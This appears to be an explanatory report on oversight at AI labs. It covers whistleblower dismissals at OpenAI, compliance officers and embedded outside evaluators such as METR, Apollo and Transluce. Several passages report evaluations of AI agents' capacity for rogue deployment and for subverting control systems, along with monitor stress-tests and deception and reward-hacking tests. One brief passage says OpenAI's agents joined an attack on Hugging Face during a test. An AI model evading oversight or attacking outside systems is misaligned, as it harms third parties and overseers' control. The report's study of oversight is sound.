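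Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

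Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral source, but the fear would make sense whichever account is true, because staff don't know which act led to the three losing their jobs.

### What evidence would settle it?

OpenAI could start with the policy that applied in August and September. If it had told Korbak in writing to use only Slack with METR, he broke a clear rule. If it had no rule on messaging apps, or knew that staff working with METR used Signal and said nothing, its case is weaker.

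A list of the people who had been given access to Astra's design would help narrow down who could have leaked it. If the article contained a correct detail that none of the three had access to, someone else must have supplied at least that part. If only a few people knew all the details and the three were among them, suspicion would be reasonable but far from proof. OpenAI's statements accuse them of mishandling information, which is a broader charge than giving it to a journalist.

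The messages would be the best evidence, but some were deleted automatically. Korbak calls automatic deletion a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, but an investigator may see it as a way to hide a leak. Because careful people and guilty people both use it, it doesn't show whether Korbak is guilty. Wang's account is easier to check because her requests to IT and her report to the executive should have left dated records.

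How OpenAI treated other people matters most for the charge of reprisal. Suppose 40 employees at Larch used an unapproved app to talk to outsiders, and 12 of them had criticised management. If Larch dismissed three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 12/40 × 11/39 × 10/38, or about 2%. If all three were critics, Larch would need to explain why it chose them. It might have a good reason, such as that those three had sent design documents while the others had only arranged lunches.

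OpenAI has the records for such a comparison. Its investigators also questioned people other than the three, and the company must know what the investigators found on those people's phones and what happened to those people afterwards. Records of when the investigators first named each suspect, and of who made the final decision, would also show whether they suspected the three from the start or identified them during the inquiry.

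The explanation may be neither a real violation nor a reprisal. Balesni said part of him wished it was just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a chaotic summer.

### The case for strict rules

OpenAI had good reason to be worried that autumn. Hacktron's intrusion had happened only a few months earlier, and staff found the hidden recorder the day before the dismissals. Some employees had also been pressing for stricter security for years. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company facing that criticism can't ignore unapproved conversations about its most valuable designs.

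Security rules cannot exempt safety researchers. Someone who studies whether a model's reasoning is readable has to know how the model reasons, which is what a rival would want to know about Astra. If safety staff could send such facts to anyone they trusted, spies would apply for safety jobs, and employees caught stealing secrets would claim they had acted out of concern for the public. Bullock and Arnold, who favour legal protection for AI whistleblowers, accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand secrets to competitors. The bill they support would cover reports to the government or within the company, but not to watchdog groups.

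A company may also have decent reasons for saying little about a dismissal. Mowshowitz grants that legal, ethical and practical obstacles could keep OpenAI from explaining a dismissal even if it had sound reasons for it. Publishing the evidence might reveal the design, identify another employee or expose the company to a lawsuit.

These arguments justify enforcing the rules against safety staff as strictly as against everyone else, but they don't justify keeping the reasons for a dismissal from the person dismissed, since she already knows whatever secrets she allegedly mishandled.

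### Written reasons and outside review

An American official who loses a clearance normally gets more explanation than Korbak says he got. An executive order President Clinton signed in 1995 requires agencies to explain the decision in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The employee can reply, hire a lawyer and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of whom must come from outside the security field. Agency heads can skip these steps in exceptional cases. A private employer in the United States can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason.

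Larch could adopt something similar without revealing any secrets. Its notice to the evaluator would name the rule, the message and the date. If the details were too sensitive for an ordinary letter, she could read them in a secure room. She could then answer a specific accusation, and Larch could not easily change its reason later.

Companies have a strong incentive not to put their reasons for a dismissal in writing, because a written reason can be used against the company in court and in the press. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI looked worse because it told Aschenbrenner explicitly why he was dismissed. A lab is therefore unlikely to adopt the practice unless it commits to it before a dispute begins.

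The reviewer should not work in security or have taken part in the decision the employee criticised. At Larch, the directors might appoint a retired judge, and managers would read her in to the compartments the case involves. She would mainly have to decide whether Larch would have dismissed an employee who did the same thing but had never objected to anything. For that, she would need a record of earlier violations and their penalties.

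Larch can cut off the evaluator's access within minutes, before hearing her answer, and keep paying her for the two weeks that a review might take. Dismissing her on the first day would add little security, because without access she can't collect anything more, and she would still remember what she has already learned.

The review must also be able to change the result. PPD-19's panels can only make recommendations to the head of the agency, who may have approved the original decision. Larch could agree in advance to follow the judge's decision unless its directors overruled her in writing.

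### Approved channels

Clear rules about outside contacts would prevent some of these disputes. Larch could name the assessors staff may consult, list the subjects that are off limits and provide a messaging tool that keeps a record. The evaluator with doubts about the pathogen tests would then have a biologist she was allowed to ask. If Larch later accused her of leaking, either side could use the record as evidence. If she still chose a private app that deletes messages automatically, Larch could more easily defend dismissing her.

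If Larch's managers can read the record, an employee who wants to criticise them will hesitate to use the tool. An outside custodian could hold the messages instead and release them only to the reviewer in a specific dispute.

OpenAI now has approved channels of a kind. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, and it chooses which employees some of them may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team from one assessor, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

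Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This guards against leaks and false rumours while still letting readers know when something is missing.

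An employee on the approved list can talk to Apollo without breaking a rule, which is what Korbak thought he was doing with METR. If an employee isn't on the list, OpenAI will hear about the approach before the conversation has properly begun. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on. OpenAI could reduce that fear by letting assessors hear an employee out first, then check with a named security contact whether the information was safe to use, and withhold the employee's name.

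## Could a compliance officer see across every compartment?

A lab could give a few employees access to every compartment that bears on its safety commitments and make it their job to check that the lab keeps those commitments. American banks, drug-testing laboratories and government agencies have had staff like this for decades. Their record suggests that giving these employees access is easier than making sure they can safely report what they find.

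Suppose Larch appoints three compliance officers and reads them in to Juniper. They can open the evaluation reports, the training run's schedule, the list of training data and the notices of internal deployments. They don't need the model's weights. They keep a list of Larch's promises and check whether Larch has kept each one. In June they would find that the evaluators had tested checkpoint 61 but staff were using checkpoint 74, and they would ask the training team what had changed in between. If they concluded that Larch had broken a promise, they would have to tell the directors, and any regulator the law named, within a week, even if the chief executive disagreed.

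Larch can choose how many of these designated witnesses to appoint, but it has less control over whether they speak up. The precedents are useful mainly as evidence about whether such witnesses do.

### Three precedents

| | Bank anti-money-laundering officer | Laboratory quality assurance unit | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Regulators expect the bank to provide whatever the job needs | Protocols, raw data and final reports of every study | All the agency's records, though the heads of some agencies can block an inquiry on national security grounds |
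| Duty to report | To the directors, and to the Treasury about suspicious transactions | To the study's director and the laboratory's management | To the head of the agency and to Congress |
| Protection from dismissal | The bank may not punish staff for telling regulators about violations, but the post has no fixed term | None specific to the job | The president can remove most of them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |

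A bank normally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and it is not allowed to warn the customer. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that at the median bank, investigators followed up on about 4% of reports. This figure is a poor measure of how useful the reports are, because police can use one without contacting the bank, but it suggests that a strict duty to report produces a large number of reports that don't help investigators.

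Nearly all those reports are about customers. An officer at an AI lab would have to report her own employer, and bank officers have a worse record of doing that. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, out of its automated monitoring over six years. It had an anti-money-laundering officer throughout, and senior compliance staff knew about the gaps, but the bank held spending down and did not close them.

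In 2007 Carolyn Wind, who ran anti-money-laundering work at HSBC's American bank, told directors on the audit committee that she needed more staff. The bank dismissed her about a month later, and she told Senate investigators she thought it was because of what she had said to the directors. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion after admitting, among other things, that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it.

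Quality assurance units exist because of a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for much of American industry. In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to discover that the company had fabricated results. The FDA's rules for laboratory safety studies followed in 1978. Section 58.35 requires every laboratory to have a unit "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who run the study it is checking. The unit inspects each study while it is under way and compares the final report with the raw data. It must also keep a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, listing the substance, start date and current status of each.

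The master schedule would be very useful at an AI lab because a skipped test leaves no transcript but would show up as a gap in the list of tests that should have happened. The unit also signs a statement in the final report that gives the dates of its inspections and of its reports to management.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many violations these units find, because FDA inspectors don't normally ask to see their findings. This practice is meant to let the units be frank with management. Their failures are more visible. In September 2024 the FDA warned two Chinese laboratories that test medical devices about problems serious enough to cast doubt on their data, and it criticised their quality assurance, among other things. A unit that reports only to management can't do much when management is responsible for the violation.

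Inspectors general have the strongest powers of the three, and one of them provides the best case for designated witnesses. John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, reviewed the agency's secret interrogation programme and reported in May 2004 that interrogators had used unauthorised methods, such as threatening a detainee with a handgun and a power drill. His staff also compared videotapes of waterboarding with the Justice Department's legal opinion and found that interrogators were pouring far more water than the opinion described. This was a joined breach, because someone with only the tapes or only the opinion couldn't have noticed it. Helgerson's office found it because it had access to both.

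Helgerson's independence had limits. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an internal inquiry into his office's work. Hayden had earlier run the NSA, whose inspector general got access to the surveillance programme ten months late.

The legal protection for inspectors general is also weaker than it looks. In 2019 the acting intelligence director withheld from Congress a whistleblower complaint about President Trump. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told Congress that the complaint existed, and Trump removed him the following April. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

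### What the labs have now

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains most of its safety commitments, has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version in 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. NDTV names the officer as Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. Under the version adopted in July 2026, he approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company isn't following it. He and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether each Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, is adequate.

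If Anthropic broke the policy by deploying a model, McCandlish would therefore probably have approved the deployment. The policy partly accounts for this. Staff can report anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't answer to him, and a complaint about his own conduct must go to at least one director. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described anonymous reports only to the officer himself. The board now gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

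The policy's governance rules don't give the officer a fixed term, protection from dismissal or an explicit right to enter every compartment, so he is much more like a senior manager with safety duties than an inspector general. In practice, though, a founder who approves deployments can probably see most of what he asks to see.

Anthropic also promises to show its full, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to its risk assessment but sensitive enough to need tighter compartments, especially as the company grew. The policy relies on readers of the full version to object if the public version leaves out too much. But they see a finished report, which may not mention tests that nobody ran, and the policy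 doesn't require them to compare it with the underlying records.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. The company created it in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member, then made it independent of management that September under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In the restructuring of October 2025, the committee stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and Kolter gained the right to observe the company's board meetings.

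That gives the committee considerable power over releases, but the committee may not know when to use it. OpenAI's announcement described briefings by company leaders and regular reports, but didn't mention a right to search internal records. The directors who heard by chance about the reported GPT-4 test in India had also depended on briefings.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of insiders. It has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, and a separate council on the most advanced AI, led by co-founder Shane Legg. Their members probably see a great deal, but they help run the organisation they are checking, and Google DeepMind has published little about which records they can open. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, leaves decisions to senior managers after experts assess the risks.

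All four companies, along with xAI and Nvidia, have since promised more by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have an internal team that checks whether its safety controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it identifies. An independent board committee should receive reports from that team, the staff who run the controls and an outside auditor.

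The internal team comes closest to Larch's three officers. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is two pages long and voluntary, and that it leaves the signatories to develop standards at regular meetings. Each company can therefore decide how far its team may see into its compartments. The team also has a narrower task than Larch's officers, so a company's monitoring could work perfectly while the company broke a promise to pause training.

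### Apollo's oversight board

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, proposed a stronger body for internal deployment. Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the paper, later moved to OpenAI and was among the three researchers the company dismissed.

One proposal would divide oversight of a lab's internal model use between two groups. An Internal Deployment Team, drawn from the lab's technical and governance staff, would test each highly advanced model before employees used it, set technical restrictions on its use and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide which staff, if any, could use the model and for what. The board could consist of independent experts. Once models became a matter of national security, government officials could take over.

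Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could itself review internal use daily, audit access permissions and order further outside assessments. It would also have dashboards and system logs that show who is using a model and flag unusual activity. If Larch's logs recorded checkpoint numbers, the board could notice that staff were using a later checkpoint than the one in the report.

The same proposal would tighten compartments for everyone else. It recommends need-to-know rules for internal models, with fewer people getting access as models become more capable. That could make sense if the board works well, but staff would be less able to notice if it didn't. The board would also be checking the results of its own decisions, a milder version of the problem with Anthropic's officer. Because the board deals with internal deployment, it might never look at a promise about training data.

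Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board can fail, because someone may have the authority to disband or overrule it. They cite OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

### Who can dismiss the officer?

An officer who depends on the chief executive for her job, her budget and the value of her shares has good reasons to interpret a promise generously. Anthropic's policy guards against this kind of bias in the outsiders who review its Risk Reports by barring them from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy has no such rule for the company's own officer, who as a founder presumably owns a large stake.

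Meta had to solve this problem for privacy when it settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for $5 billion in 2019. It agreed to have compliance officers whom only an independent committee of its board, not the chief executive, can remove. The officers and the chief executive must each certify to the FTC that the company is following its privacy programme, and a false certification can bring criminal penalties.

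A lab could copy that arrangement without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic has a suitable body in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as independent. The trust elects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. It already has to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. If the board chose the officer and the trust had to agree to any dismissal, neither could remove an inconvenient officer on its own. A single fixed term of perhaps five years would also help, because an officer who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. Her budget would need similar protection, since TD Bank could keep its monitoring weak without dismissing anyone.

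Even a fully independent officer can only hold a lab to its current commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive argued that it made no sense to be bound alone while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy depends mainly on trust, because the company can change it at any time.

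The board has to approve such changes and Anthropic publishes them, but people can still miss them. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. When it released such a model in May 2025, a journalist drew attention to the missing promise in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. A marked-up copy on its website showed the change, but the main list of revisions didn't highlight it. Larch's officers could have a duty to tell all staff, in plain language, whenever Larch weakens a promise. Under Anthropic's policy the officer helps propose the changes, so he isn't the best person to criticise them.

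### A target for spies

A foreign intelligence service would especially like to recruit someone who can enter every compartment. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, worked in counterintelligence. The FBI once asked him to study who might have betrayed its Soviet sources, although he had betrayed some of them himself. He also searched the FBI's case files to see if anyone suspected him, without attracting suspicion.

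Larch could limit the damage a recruited officer could do by giving no officer access to all three compartments. Suppose the first can see evaluation and training, the second training and deployment, and the third evaluation and deployment. A spy who recruited one of them would get only two compartments, but any two officers could together see all three. In the case of the untested checkpoint, the third officer would see the numbers 61 and 74 and would only have to ask a colleague how much the training in between had changed the model. This only works if the officers talk to each other regularly, which compartmentalization normally discourages.

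Compliance officers could also read documents in a secure room without being able to copy them. Access logs would record what they opened, but someone would have to read the logs, and apparently no one did that for Hanssen's searches. If Larch's managers read the logs, though, they could see which promise an officer was investigating and prepare an answer. The logs could go to the board's committee instead, and the security team could see only unusual patterns, such as an officer opening 900 files in one night.

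### Can she read the evidence?

Quality assurance units mostly compare what happened with a written plan, so they don't need to be better scientists than the people they check. A lawyer with a good checklist could do the same for many of an AI lab's promises. She could notice that nobody had tested checkpoint 74, for example, even if she didn't understand how Juniper works.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows the limits of that approach (Anthropic, 2026). The company found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, which anyone could have discovered by checking the dates. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Only someone who knew how to test models would have noticed this second lapse. It was potentially the more serious one, because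 a model can look safer than it is when a test doesn't bring out its full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal.

At least one of Larch's officers should therefore be an experienced evaluator, with the right to have tests rerun. She will also need help reading so many records. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to have AI analyse records of all its critical development work for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI, and for training that conflicts with its published principles for its models. An officer could use such a system to search for broken promises, as long as the people she was checking didn't control what it looked for. She would still have to read a sample of the records herself, because the model reading them might be the one under investigation.

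### An excuse not to look

Once Larch has compliance officers, an engineer who notices something odd may assume the officers already know about it. Managers may assume the same, and directors may take the officers' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Personal liability can keep compliance officers from ignoring problems. In 2014 the Treasury fined Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, $1 million for failing to stop fraud. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work in the money-transfer industry. But a lab that threatened its officers with fines might struggle to recruit good ones, and those it hired might report every trivial doubt to protect themselves, as banks seem to do.

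Requiring compliance officers to state what they haven't seen would do more for everyone else. The requirement would extend the signed statement that quality assurance units already write. Larch's officers might tell all staff each quarter that they had checked Juniper's evaluations up to 20 May, that they hadn't examined the later training stage, and that the research director had refused their request for the list of training data. None of this would help a rival much. An engineer who had worked on the later stage would know that nobody had checked it, and the research director would have to explain her refusal to the board.

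## How much do outside evaluators inside the labs see?

Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can see far more than the public and, on the questions they study, probably more than most employees. But the labs choose the evaluators, negotiate what they may examine and can remove evidence from their reports. Someone in this position, usually called an embedded evaluator, has access to some or most of what the lab's staff can see. Because she has another employer, the lab can't fire her as it could fire a compliance officer, but it can decide not to invite her back.

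METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' abilities, has done much of this work. It doesn't accept payment for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to models and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in 2025, it worked partly from internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Evaluators have since gained considerably more access.

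### Four labs in one month

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

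METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that none of them could veto. But any company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved its disclosures. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to suspect that another was missing.

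The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those choices did little harm to a study of rogue agents in general, but they would matter more in a report on whether a particular lab had kept a promise.

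### Two projects at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and on 26 August it published what it called a "brief independent investigation". It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to NPR, Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and a second outside evaluator, and he complained inside the company about METR's limited access before it dismissed him. Evaluators who arrive after an incident depend heavily on the lab for access because the lab holds the logs.

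METR and Redwood Research, the non-profit where Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist, also ran a three-week pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI later wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitors, the systems that watch its models for misbehaviour. Evaluators can learn a lot about one safeguard from such a test without seeing much of the rest of the company.

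### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Ordinary employees could therefore talk to METR without worrying that they were breaking a rule.

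Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR had asked developers the day before to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that METR said its report would describe the limits of its work.

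These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access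 and freedom to publish after the review.

It isn't clear whether METR can see model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists architecture as off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. But an earlier story from the same day, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details" from METR's reports. If METR can see the architecture, even without being able to describe it, six outsiders can check claims that would otherwise rest on Anthropic's word.

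How much this matters depends on the promise. An evaluator who knew how much each new method added to Juniper's effective computing power could check whether Larch had tested the model each time that power quadrupled, even if she didn't know how the methods worked. But suppose Larch has also promised to keep Juniper's reasoning readable, and the training team changes the architecture so that the model does more of its thinking in numbers that people can't interpret. Without access to the architecture, she might notice that Juniper was writing shorter explanations, but she couldn't tell whether it was thinking less or just writing down less of its thinking.

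### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR was already studying Anthropic when the company announced the tiers. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. This matters for safety because a lab whose AI greatly speeds up its research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic arranged this project before it promised to embed evaluators and treats the two as separate.

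The team received benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. It read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews covered a broad range of topics agreed in advance, but not particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

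METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. That range is a rough judgement by researchers who still disagreed with each other.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. After October 2025, its models' scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other labs' models are included.

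METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that the public couldn't use. Mowshowitz thinks that someone with access only to the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

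The staff interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, but hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait three weeks for a training run to finish.

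### Most of the best evidence removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

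The agreement for this project let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Under the October terms for embedded evaluators, it would have to place each redaction in one of a few categories. Anthropic might still have redacted some of the missing evidence. For example, if a change in architecture had made a training method more efficient, Anthropic could probably have redacted that explanation under either agreement. But under the October terms, it would have been harder to justify redacting, say, the number of employees on a team.

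METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal given the stakes. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts, who can't see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on X that METR had had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen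 the risks METR was worried about.

McCandlish's argument is strong for the causes of the acceleration but weaker for its size, because a rival who learns that Anthropic has doubled its pace still doesn't know how. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the pros and cons and would publish its own analysis within weeks.

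### Two versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had shown METR a private version of the August report as well as the public one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

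According to KSL, METR also wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reader could have believed every sentence in the public report and still underestimated the acceleration. Only someone who had seen non-public evidence could have pointed this out.

Employees who see Anthropic's unredacted risk reports could have compared the two versions, but saying publicly what METR said would have meant criticising their own company. Outsiders can also correct smaller mistakes. When METR reviewed the same section of the February risk report, with access to non-public material, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

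### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on their task, assessors can see some of the checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents that OpenAI's researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can redact confidential information before the assessors publish.

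Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the systems meant to keep them under control. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

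METR will begin with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, it can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments, using checkpoints and records of training, testing and monitoring. It also plans to reassess OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work at OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December, reviewing tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can see the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends. It isn't paying Transluce, but it covers the computing costs.

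Transluce can't publish any results about models that are used only inside OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will tell the public what extra access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

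Goodfire is the least like an inspector. It studies what happens inside models, and its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its assessments are primarily for those researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

| Arrangement | Scale | What evaluators can see | What the lab can withhold or redact |
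|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four labs | One month | Each lab's most capable internal models and facts about their use | Any non-public information |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Data on training and progress; about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what the risk assessment teams see | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture |
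| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, data and approved staff | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run at first | Checkpoints and records from that run | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

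### What employees can tell Apollo

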